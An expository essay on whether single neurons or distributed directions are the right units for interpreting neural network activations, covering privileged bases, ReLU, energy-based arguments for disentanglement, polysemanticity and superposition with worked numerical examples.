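# Local and distributed representations in neural networks: is there a correct basis for interpreting activations?

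## Neurons, directions and changes of basis

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector. If a layer applies its nonlinear function to each number separately, each position in the list is a neuron.

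Training sets the weights through many small corrections, so no programmer decides what the activations will represent. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, and they disagree about which units to interpret. Some interpret individual neurons. Others look for combinations of neurons, because they think the network spreads each meaningful property over many of them. It is also possible that no single set of units is right, and that several descriptions of the same layer are equally good.

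### Activations as points in a space

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an input gives them activations of 3 and 1. The activation vector (3, 1) can be plotted as a point on graph paper, three units along the first neuron's axis and one unit along the second's. Each input gives a point, so a data set gives a cloud of points. Real layers often have thousands of neurons and so thousands of axes. Nobody can picture that many dimensions, but lengths and angles are calculated the same way as in two.

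A direction is an arrow from the origin of this space. The first neuron's axis is the direction (1, 0), while (0.6, 0.8) points between the two axes and combines both neurons. We find how far a point reaches along a direction of length 1 by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. For the point (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

A neuron in the next layer computes this kind of weighted sum before it applies its nonlinear function, so the next layer can read a slanted direction as easily as it can read a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect that networks represent features (the properties of the input that they use) as directions, but the argument doesn't determine which directions.

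A basis is a set of directions that gives every point exactly one set of coordinates. The neuron axes are a basis. Rotating them together, so that they stay at right angles, produces another basis, in which the same points have new coordinates. Multiplying the old coordinates by an orthogonal matrix gives the new ones. Orthogonal matrices, which also include reflections, preserve all lengths and angles, so the cloud of points keeps its shape.

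### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the classic definitions of local and distributed codes. In a local code, each concept has its own computing element. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many concepts.

Here are four concepts, each represented in three codes. The coloured shapes come from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, via Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023), which has the same title as the 1986 chapter.

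| Concept | Four neurons | Two neurons | Two neurons, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The four-neuron code is local. It uses only four of the 16 possible patterns of four on-off neurons, but the extra neurons let the layer hold a red circle and a blue square at once, as (1, 0, 0, 1), and let a later neuron pick out any subset of the four concepts with a weighted sum and a cut-off. The two-neuron code allows neither. Adding the patterns for a red circle, (1, 1), and a blue square, (0, 0), gives (1, 1), which is the pattern for a red circle alone, and no weighted sum with a cut-off separates red circles and blue squares from the other two concepts.

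Whether a code is local depends partly on the list of concepts. Both two-neuron codes are distributed if the concepts are the four coloured shapes. But in the unshuffled code, the first neuron represents "red" and the second represents "circle", so that code is local if the concepts are colours and shapes. In the shuffled code, the second neuron fires for red circles and blue squares, which have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

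We can also get a distributed code simply by rotating the four-neuron code, so that a red circle becomes (½, ½, ½, ½), a red square (½, −½, ½, −½), a blue circle (½, ½, −½, −½) and a blue square (½, −½, −½, ½). Every neuron now takes part in every concept, yet the four arrows still have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Olah calls this a trivial sense of "distributed" and sets it aside, because the geometry is the same as before. But it is trivial only to someone who already knows the rotation. A researcher who doesn't, and who looks at one neuron at a time, will see four meaningless units. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* distinguishes local from distributed units by whether an observer can interpret a unit by itself or only alongside the others.

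The contrast between local and distributed representations comes from neuroscience, where the usual example of a local representation is the "grandmother cell". Around 1969 the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT a made-up story about a surgeon who finds some 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a mother. The surgeon removes them from the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, who wakes up knowing what a mother is but with no memory of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the history of this story and of a similar but serious proposal, the "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, places and other categories that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in 1967. The rival idea was ensemble coding, in which one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and only the pattern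 across all the cells identifies a particular grandmother.

Recordings did not clearly favour either side. Gross and colleagues found cells in monkeys that fire selectively for faces, but even the most selective of these usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of faces. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a famous human neuron that fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and also for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. The idea of a grandmother cell was also never very precise. Barwich (2019) points out in *The Value of Failure in Science* that scientists wavered over whether such a cell should respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother, which is the same problem as with the coloured shapes.

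### Why a linear network has no special axes

A neuroscientist who records single cells with an electrode has to start from those cells, but someone studying an artificial network can read every activation in a layer and describe them using any axes. If the network has no nonlinear functions, its computation doesn't favour any choice of axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) illustrates this with a two-layer network, and the result can be checked with small numbers.

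Suppose the first weight matrix has rows (2, 3) and (4, 1). For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second weight matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (2, −1), maps (5, 5) to the output (15, 5).

The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates the hidden layer by about 53 degrees, moving the point (5, 5) to (−1, 7). Building this rotation into the first weight matrix and the opposite rotation into the second gives a new network.

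| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first matrix | (2, 3) and (4, 1) | (−2, 1) and (4, 3) |
| Hidden activations for input (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |
| Rows of the second matrix | (1, 2) and (2, −1) | (−1, 2) and (2, 1) |
| Output | (15, 5) | (15, 5) |

The outputs agree for every input because the second matrix times the first has rows (10, 5) and (0, 5) in both networks. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and O is the rotation, then W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x, because O⁻¹ undoes O.

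For inputs a and b, the first hidden unit computes 2a + 3b in the original network and −2a + b in the rotated one. A researcher who worked out what that unit means would have learned only about one way of writing the function down, not about the function itself. Elhage and colleagues make the same argument with any invertible matrix, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, so the angles between directions can also change. Their example is word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Inspecting single coordinates of these vectors makes little sense, so researchers construct directions, for instance by taking the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

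### What ReLU changes

Most layers contain a nonlinear function. A standard one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Rotating a vector by 45 degrees before applying ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating it afterward.

| Starting point | ReLU, then rotate | Rotate, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
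| (1, −1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The next weight matrix cannot compensate for applying the rotation before ReLU. The points (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) stay distinct if ReLU is applied first, but if the rotation is applied first, ReLU maps both to (0, 0), and no later layer can separate them.

With two neurons, ReLU leaves one quadrant of the plane unchanged, flattens two onto the neuron axes and collapses the fourth to the origin. With K neurons there are 2^K such regions, as *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) notes, and the boundaries between them always line up with the neuron axes. Swapping two neurons or doubling one doesn't change the network's output if the next matrix compensates, so the order and scale of the neurons remain arbitrary. The next matrix cannot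 compensate for a general rotation.

### Three questions under one name

Researchers say that a layer like this has a privileged basis, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use it when something in the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, require only that the architecture distinguish the axes from other directions. Brown and colleagues ask whether individual neurons carry significant features, and then whether separate networks converge on one basis.

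So there are three questions here:

- Does the computation treat the neuron axes differently from other directions?
- Do meaningful features lie along those axes?
- Do separately trained networks arrive at the same axes, with the same features on them?

The term "privileged basis" is most useful when it means only that the architecture or the training process treats the axes specially. The claim that features are axis-aligned, meaning that they lie along single neurons, goes further. The ReLU example shows that the architecture treats the axes specially, but not that features align with them.

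Features can lie off the neuron axes even when those axes are privileged, as a toy network shows. Suppose it sorts photographs using two features, "cat" and "car", whose strengths c and r are never negative. The hidden layer has two ReLU neurons. A cat drives both equally and a car drives only the first, so the activations are (c + r, c) and the cat feature lies on the diagonal. Neither activation is negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The next layer reads the cat's strength from the second neuron and gets the car's by subtracting the second neuron from the first. The first neuron is polysemantic because it fires for both cats and cars, a pairing taken from Bereska and Gavves. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, is a separate reason for features to lie off the axes, and it is absent here because the network has two neurons for two features.

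In the same toy example, networks with the same privileged axes can learn different representations. Another training run might produce (c + r, r), and another (c, r), with one neuron per feature. Later layers can compute the same function from any of these layers, and all of them apply ReLU along the neuron axes, but reordering or rescaling the neurons cannot turn one into another.

These possibilities occur in trained networks. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to its neurons one by one. Elhage and colleagues class the values just after that step, called the MLP activations, as having a privileged basis. They still found it hard to form hypotheses about the neurons, except for some at roughly 5% of the model's depth, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. When Brown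 and colleagues rotated the layers of a trained image classifier, its accuracy fell, and retraining the layers above could not recover the loss. Yet networks that started from different random weights did not end up with matching neurons.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, with activation functions that single out axes other than the neurons'. After training, the activation vectors clustered around those axes and not around the neurons'. Activation functions therefore seem to pull activations towards the directions they single out, at least in small networks. However, clustering around an axis doesn't show that the axis represents a concept, and Bird says that such alignment suggests a local code without proving one.

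The residual stream, the running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to, is the part of a transformer that should resemble the linear example. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by what looks like a random rotation, and that a single rotation fitted to each pair of models translates directions from one to the other. Still, the coordinates are not quite as arbitrary as the architecture implies. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute the special coordinates they studied to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training.

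### Naming the parts

To explain a network, a researcher has to name its parts before describing how they interact. Choosing good parts greatly reduces the work. Ten independent yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, but a researcher who knows the ten features does not have to study each combination separately. Olah considers this reduction critical to any real understanding of neural networks.

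The choice of basis also affects the size of the circuits researchers find. A circuit is a small set of internal units that accounts for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement ("The parents are", "The parent is") in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used MLP activations as units, then MLP outputs, which are the same activations multiplied by a matrix that maps them into the coordinates of the residual stream. The circuits found in the activations were about 100 times smaller.

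## The case for single neurons

Neuroscientists argued for the single cell as the unit of explanation long before large artificial networks existed. The classic statement is *Single Units and Sensation*, a 1972 paper by the British visual neuroscientist Horace Barlow. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* lists the five principles, which Barlow called dogmas, of this "neuron doctrine". According to the doctrine, the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest active neurons. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each of which represents a pattern of events about as complex as what a single word names. Rapid firing in such a neuron indicates high certainty that its pattern is present.

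On this view, several neurons are active at once and each has its own meaning, much as several words make up a sentence, so the brain doesn't need a separate "grandmother cell" for each person it recognizes. Barlow also made a stronger claim, that an account of what one cell does, how it affects other cells and how it responds to them is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". David Marr, another vision scientist, agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells are doing, but objected that such an account leaves out what they are computing. The same objection applies to artificial networks, because we can read every weight and activation in a network and still not know what it is doing.

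Thorpe's 1989 comparison of local and distributed coding, the source of the coloured shapes example, helps show how much a defender of single neurons has to claim. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. A "semi-local" code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. A "semi-distributed" code also represents colours and shapes separately, but two neurons together might signal green. A "highly distributed" code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 16 patterns.

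A researcher can interpret each neuron of the semi-local code alone, so the case for single neurons requires only one neuron per feature, not one per object. The highly distributed code uses fewer neurons but, as Olah notes, a weighted sum generally cannot pick out a colour or a shape from it, and it has no good way to represent intermediate cases, such as a purple square with rounded corners. Hinton and colleagues, who developed the case for distributed codes, granted that local codes are easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of its knowledge. In a later chapter, *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, Thorpe raises the possibility that the cortex supplying the hippocampus contains both highly distributed and highly local codes.

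The local code also shows a danger in looking for directions other than single neurons. Adding the activations of the four neurons for red shapes gives a perfect detector of red, so a researcher who searches for a "red" direction will find one. But each neuron in this code stands for a particular coloured shape, and Olah doubts that we should count "red" as one of the code's features.

### Neurons come with the model

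Neurons are already part of an artificial network, so a researcher can study them without training anything else. The main alternative is to learn new directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that approximately rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. If the activation vector is (3, 1) and the SAE produces (2.8, 1.1), an explanation based on the SAE leaves out a remainder of (0.2, −0.1), which the network may be using. Neurons leave no remainder, because multiplying each neuron's activation by its outgoing weights and adding up the results gives exactly what the neurons contribute to the next stage.

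Arora and colleagues make this argument for language models. When they built circuits from SAE directions, they let the circuits include the remainder as an extra unit, although it has no interpretation. They also point out that learned directions can be polysemantic, and that using SAEs to follow a model through training takes extra computation, while its neurons are already available at every step. Because their neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits, they recommend fully exploring the neurons first. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

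A random rotation of the neurons also represents the activations exactly and needs no training, so exactness alone doesn't justify choosing neurons. Neurons differ from the rotated units because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

### Why saving energy can favour one factor per neuron

None of this explains why training would give a neuron a single meaning. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason based on the facts that brain cells cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy.

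Suppose a layer has to store two factors, such as the size and the brightness of an object, each on a scale from −1 to 1. All values are equally likely and the factors are independent, so the possible inputs fill a square. The layer has two neurons with nonnegative activations. Its penalty is the sum of their squared activations, averaged over all inputs.

One option is to give each factor its own neuron. A factor can be as low as −1, so each neuron has to add 1 to stay non-negative. The average square of a factor is 1/3 and the shift adds 1, so each neuron has an average squared activation of 4/3, for a total of 8/3 across the layer.

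Another option is to rotate the code by 45 degrees. Before any shift, one neuron's activation is then (x + y)/√2 and the other's is (x − y)/√2, where x and y are the two factors. Each neuron's average squared activation is still 1/3. But the first neuron falls to −√2 when both factors are −1, and the second does when x = −1 and y = 1. Each neuron therefore needs a shift of √2, which raises its average squared activation by 2, to 7/3. The total for the layer is 14/3, much higher than without mixing.

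Whittington and colleagues prove a general version. It covers any number of independent factors with mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same range from −a to a, as long as each neuron is a weighted sum of factors plus a shift. For a fixed total variance C across the neurons, the lowest cost for a given set of weights is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a²S.

For every pair of different factors, each neuron contributes to S twice the product of the sizes of its weights on those two factors. The first part of the formula is the same for every code with that variance, and the second part is zero only if no neuron mixes factors. In the example, the first part is 8/3. Each of the two neurons in the mixed code has two weights of size 1/√2 and contributes 2 × ½ = 1, so S is 2 and the total is 14/3.

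A second theorem covers networks that receive only a scrambled version of the factors, under extra conditions on the scrambling and on the weights that read out the neurons. In simulations with six hidden factors, linear networks separated the factors only when Whittington and colleagues required non-negative activations and penalised both large activations and large weights. Dropping any one of these constraints produced neurons that mixed factors. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the same constraints could explain brain cells that respond to particular concepts, though only for concepts that other cells read out.

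### When mixing is cheaper

Now suppose that the two factors are never extreme together, so that |x| + |y| is at most 1 and the inputs evenly fill a diamond instead of a square. Each factor still goes down to −1, so separate neurons still need a shift of 1, but the mixed neurons now go down only to −1/√2. The average square of each factor drops to 1/6 because extreme values are rarer, and rotation doesn't change this average.

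| Inputs | Code | Shift | Cost per neuron | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | One factor per neuron | 1 | 1/3 + 1 | 8/3 |
| Square | Mixed | √2 | 1/3 + 2 | 14/3 |
| Diamond | One factor per neuron | 1 | 1/6 + 1 | 7/3 |
| Diamond | Mixed | 1/√2 | 1/6 + 1/2 | 4/3 |

The mixed code now uses less energy. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived the exact condition for this change in linear autoencoders with more neurons than factors. One factor per neuron is optimal if and only if the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains all of it, encloses a certain ellipse. The ellipse depends on the factors' lowest values and on their correlations. For two uncorrelated factors that run from −1 to 1, it is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside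 the diamond. One factor per neuron remains optimal when the square's corners are cut off, as long as the cuts remove only points with |x| + |y| above √2, or about 1.41, because the circle still fits inside.

Correlated factors can therefore still get their own neurons if every combination of their extreme values occurs. But removing even a single data point can make mixing optimal, as it does in one of Dorrell and colleagues' examples.

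Their theorem is about linear networks, but they also tested the idea in nonlinear ones. In one task, a network had to report which region of an image contained a single lit pixel and where the pixel lay within that region. With ReLU and penalties on activations and weights, the hidden neurons specialised in either region or position when the two were independent. Removing the corner combinations of region and position from the data made the neurons mix the two, while removing the diagonal combinations did not.

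Experiments on rodents fit the same pattern. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, shifted their firing towards rewards in one experiment but not in another. Whittington and colleagues point out that animals in the first experiment kept running the same routes between rewards, so their behaviour and position did not vary freely. This explanation came after the fact, but it accounts for the apparent contradiction.

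There is a more basic problem with applying the energy argument to nonlinear networks. The published version of Whittington and colleagues' second theorem did not assume that each neuron is a linear function of the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected paper gives a counterexample that uses the original square of inputs. It has four neurons. Two of them share the mixed sum (x + y)/√2, with one active when the sum is positive and the other when it is negative, and the remaining two share (x − y)/√2 in the same way. No neuron needs an upward shift, and the total cost is only 2/3. The best linear code with read-out weights of the same overall size costs 4/3. (This is less than the earlier 8/3 because larger read-out weights allow smaller activations.)

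The energy is also 2/3 when the unmixed factors are split by sign, since rotation preserves squared length. So in this example, once neurons can split values by sign, as ReLU neurons can, saving energy is no reason to prefer one factor per neuron.

The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers and the same penalties, and every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures of them. When they cubed the inputs, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later ones separated them. It isn't clear how far these results apply to large language models. Training commonly penalises large weights but less often large activations, and the gated feed-forward blocks in models such as Llama produce both positive and negative activations.

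### Neurons that respond to several things

The main objection to using single neurons as the basis for interpretation is that many of them are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues observe that this makes networks much harder to interpret. Polysemantic neurons don't fit Barlow's picture, in which a neuron has roughly the meaning of a word.

A defender can reply that a neuron may be the right causal unit without representing a single concept. In the toy network for cats and cars, the first neuron fires for both, but its effect on the next layer is simple. Raising its activation by 1 always raises the car score by 1 and doesn't change the cat score. If we knew the effects of every neuron, we could predict what the layer does without naming any concepts.

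I think this is a good reply as far as causes go, but it gives up a lot of Barlow's doctrine.

The toy network represents a cat with both neurons together, so reading that representation amounts to reading a direction.

### What would count against neurons

Researchers can test the causal claim by removing neurons and measuring the effect. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Their units were filters, which each apply the same weights at every position in an image. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting those four to zero cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units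 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy across all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 units instead left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

If removing the most selective units had made no difference, that would have been evidence against using single neurons as the basis. Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels (2002) came closer to that result in monkeys. They found neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, that responded to specific categories, but leaving those neurons out of the analysis did not reduce categorisation performance. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) cites this as evidence that such cells have little or no effect on recognition, and adds that no one has been reported to lose the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object. Neither point is decisive, because leaving cells out of an analysis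 is different from silencing them in the animal, and a brain with many cells for each concept could lose some of them without visible harm.

Bau and colleagues' result doesn't settle the matter either, since it shows that some neurons are important but not that neurons are better units than other directions. If removing 20 directions that each combine several neurons, chosen in the same way, reduced accuracy on ski resorts as much and on everything else as little, neurons would be no better than those directions as causal units. The case for neurons would also be weaker if circuits built from randomly rotated activations were as small as circuits built from neurons.

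There is already some evidence against treating neurons as the units of meaning. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* found directions in an image classifier that scored as more interpretable than its neurons. The energy argument is separate, and its prediction would be wrong if networks trained with non-negative activations and energy penalties regularly mixed, in single neurons, factors whose extreme values occur in every combination.

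## The case for directions spread over many neurons

Hinton and colleagues originally argued for distributed codes on the grounds that networks can learn and store more with them, which had little to do with interpretation. One of their main examples was generalisation. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network generalises in this way automatically if it represents similar animals with overlapping patterns. If each animal instead has its own neuron, with its own connections, learning about chimpanzees changes nothing for gorillas unless some extra process transfers what was learned.

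Suppose one neuron is active for every ape and each species also has a neuron of its own. A later neuron scores how much an animal likes onions, and its weights start at zero. Training on chimpanzees raises the weights from the two active neurons by 0.5 each, so chimpanzees now score 1 and gorillas score 0.5. If the network is then trained to give gibbons a score of 0, the weights from the ape neuron and the gibbon neuron fall by 0.25 each. The gorilla's score drops to 0.25, which is still above its starting score of 0.

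The lesson transfers because the two patterns overlap. The dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures this overlap, and rotating both patterns together leaves it unchanged. We could rotate this code until no neuron meant "ape", and the network would generalise in the same way. So the argument favours overlapping patterns over one neuron per species, but it doesn't establish whether "ape" has its own neuron.

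A second argument is that spreading information over many neurons can make a code more accurate. Suppose a layer records the position of a dot. If each neuron covers its own tiny zone, almost all of them are off almost all the time, which wastes capacity. A neuron that is on half the time carries one bit of information, while one that is on 1% of the time carries only 0.08 bits. Hinton and colleagues recommend "coarse coding", in which each neuron covers a large zone that overlaps many others. Each active neuron then narrows down the dot's position less, but only a small area lies inside all the active zones at once. When the layer records k properties, the accuracy is proportional to the number of neurons times the zones' radius to the power k − 1. An edge in three-dimensional space has six properties, so doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

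Coarse coding fails when many dots appear together, because they fall into the same zones and the active neurons no longer show which dots are present. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the gaps between dots that appear at the same time. Distributed codes save neurons only if the things they represent are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

### When concepts can replace neurons

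If concepts are patterns, perhaps we can describe a network entirely in terms of concepts, without mentioning its neurons. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky considered this in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). *Harmonic Grammar* (Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, 1990) summarises a result from Smolensky's 1986 work. Any network whose distributed patterns add together has a matching network with a local code, which describes the original network at a higher level. We get the matching network by rotating the coordinates until the axes lie along the meaningful patterns.

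A network with one unit per concept can exactly reproduce a linear network that represents concepts as patterns over many neurons, provided there are as many independent patterns as neurons. Let the columns of a matrix P be the patterns and let the vector s list their strengths, so that the activation vector is Ps. If the next step multiplies the activations by a matrix M, the new strengths are P⁻¹MPs. A network with one unit per concept and weights P⁻¹MP computes the same strengths.

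ReLU breaks the match because it can make the new strength of one concept depend on the strength of another. Suppose concept A is the pattern (1, 1) and concept B is (1, −1). If A has strength 1 and B has strength 3, the neurons receive (4, −2), and ReLU turns this into (4, 0), which is A at strength 2 plus B at strength 2. But if A has strength 1 and B is absent, the neurons receive (1, 1) and A stays at strength 1. We therefore can't reproduce this step by applying a separate function to each concept. The description in terms of concepts is exact only when ReLU has no negative values to set to zero, as in the cat-and-car network.

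Legendre and colleagues accept that higher-level descriptions will often be approximate or incomplete, but they found one useful for grammar. They assumed that a network settles into the activations with the highest "harmony", a number measuring how well the activations fit the weights. Harmony is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a weight by two activations. When the network is described in terms of patterns instead of neurons, harmony can be rewritten exactly as a sum of terms for single constituents and for pairs of them.

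Legendre and colleagues fitted those terms to data on French intransitive verbs, and for 758 of 760 sentence types the resulting model correctly predicted whether speakers accept the sentence. That is a good result for a theory of grammar, but they never built the neural network that the model is supposed to summarise, so we cannot tell from this result how much such a summary leaves out.

### More directions than neurons

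A layer can represent many more features than it has neurons, and when it does, the features can't all have neurons of their own. This is a stronger argument for distributed codes than the fact that the axes can be rotated, since rotation only exchanges one set of directions for another of the same size.

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. To show this, we can choose each entry of a direction to be +1/√n or −1/√n by a fair coin flip, which gives every direction length 1. The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals the average of n coin flips, each counted as +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it is larger than ε in size is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). A set of N directions has fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair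 overlaps by more than ε is less than N²e^(−nε²/2). When N = e^(nε²/4), that chance is less than 1, so some set of N directions has no pair that overlaps by more than ε.

For 1,000 neurons and a maximum overlap of 0.2, the formula gives about 22,000 directions, with every pair within 12 degrees of perpendicular. For 2,000 neurons, it gives about 485 million.

These directions cannot all be in use at once. If k features are active at strength 1 in a layer of n neurons, their small overlaps with an inactive feature typically add up to a disturbance of about √(k/n). With 1,000 neurons, ten active features disturb the others by about 0.1, which a cut-off can remove, but a thousand disturb them by about 1, which is as strong as a real signal. So the features again have to be sparse. Elhage and colleagues argue that many are, because most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head and most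 words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

### A network that learns to share

This argument shows that superposition is possible, but training might not find it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a small network that has to squeeze a long list of features into a short activation vector and then recover the list. The input x lists the strengths of the features. Each feature is absent (strength 0) with probability S, and otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

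h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the directions that the network gives to the features, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The matrix Wᵀ then measures how far h reaches along each direction, and b adds a fixed number, the bias, for each feature. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

which is the squared error for each feature, weighted by its importance Iᵢ and added up over all inputs.

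The simplest case has two equally important features and a one-dimensional h. The network can use the dimension for the first feature alone and always output the average for the second. It can also represent the features as opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, h is positive and the outputs before ReLU are x₁ and −x₁. ReLU changes the second to 0, so both outputs are right. Without ReLU, the second output would be wrong whenever the first feature was active, which is why a purely linear network gains nothing by sharing the dimension.

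Sharing fails when both features are active. For example, if both have strength 1, they cancel and the network outputs two zeros. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. With weights of size 1 and no bias, the expected loss from sharing is p²/3, while the loss from dropping the second feature is p/3 − p²/4. When both features are always active, the loss from sharing is four times as large as the loss from dropping one (0.333 against 0.083). When each is active 10% of the time, it is about a ninth as large (0.0033 against 0.0308). The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found sharp changes of this kind both in theory and in trained networks.

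They also trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, in which each feature was 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. As the features became sparser, it also stored extra ones in opposite pairs, with the less important features sharing dimensions first. When the features were very sparse, all of them overlapped. The version without ReLU stored only the top five at every level of sparsity.

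### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and two dimensions, the network learned to store two features at right angles when the features were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

When directions of length 1 form a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.309. The others are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.809. The table shows the output for three inputs, with a bias of −0.309 and every active feature at strength 1.

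| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 | Output | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Before bias and ReLU | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Before bias and ReLU | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | Output | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

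When one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative overlaps and the bias removes the positive ones, leaving only the correct feature, at 0.691 instead of 1. Longer directions and a larger bias could restore it to 1, but a feature with a strength below about 0.31 would still give an output of zero. When two neighbouring features are active, the network recovers both exactly. When features 1 and 3 are active, the output is zero for both and positive for feature 2, which is inactive.

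If each feature is active 10% of the time, about 33% of inputs have exactly one active feature, and fewer than 4% have exactly two active features that are not neighbours. The network makes these errors, but it stores three more features than it has dimensions.

The hidden layer here is linear, so its two axes are arbitrary and rotating the whole pentagon does not change the output. Elhage and colleagues found that when the hidden layer has its own nonlinear function, some neurons can represent a single feature while others are polysemantic. They also found that small networks can compute with features in superposition, for instance by taking their absolute values. They say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks, and they suspect that the tidy geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

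### The linear representation hypothesis

The toy network represents features as directions because Elhage and colleagues built it that way. The linear representation hypothesis holds that trained networks do this too. An activation vector is then a sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

in which each feature contributes its direction multiplied by its strength. The features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. A well-known piece of evidence comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

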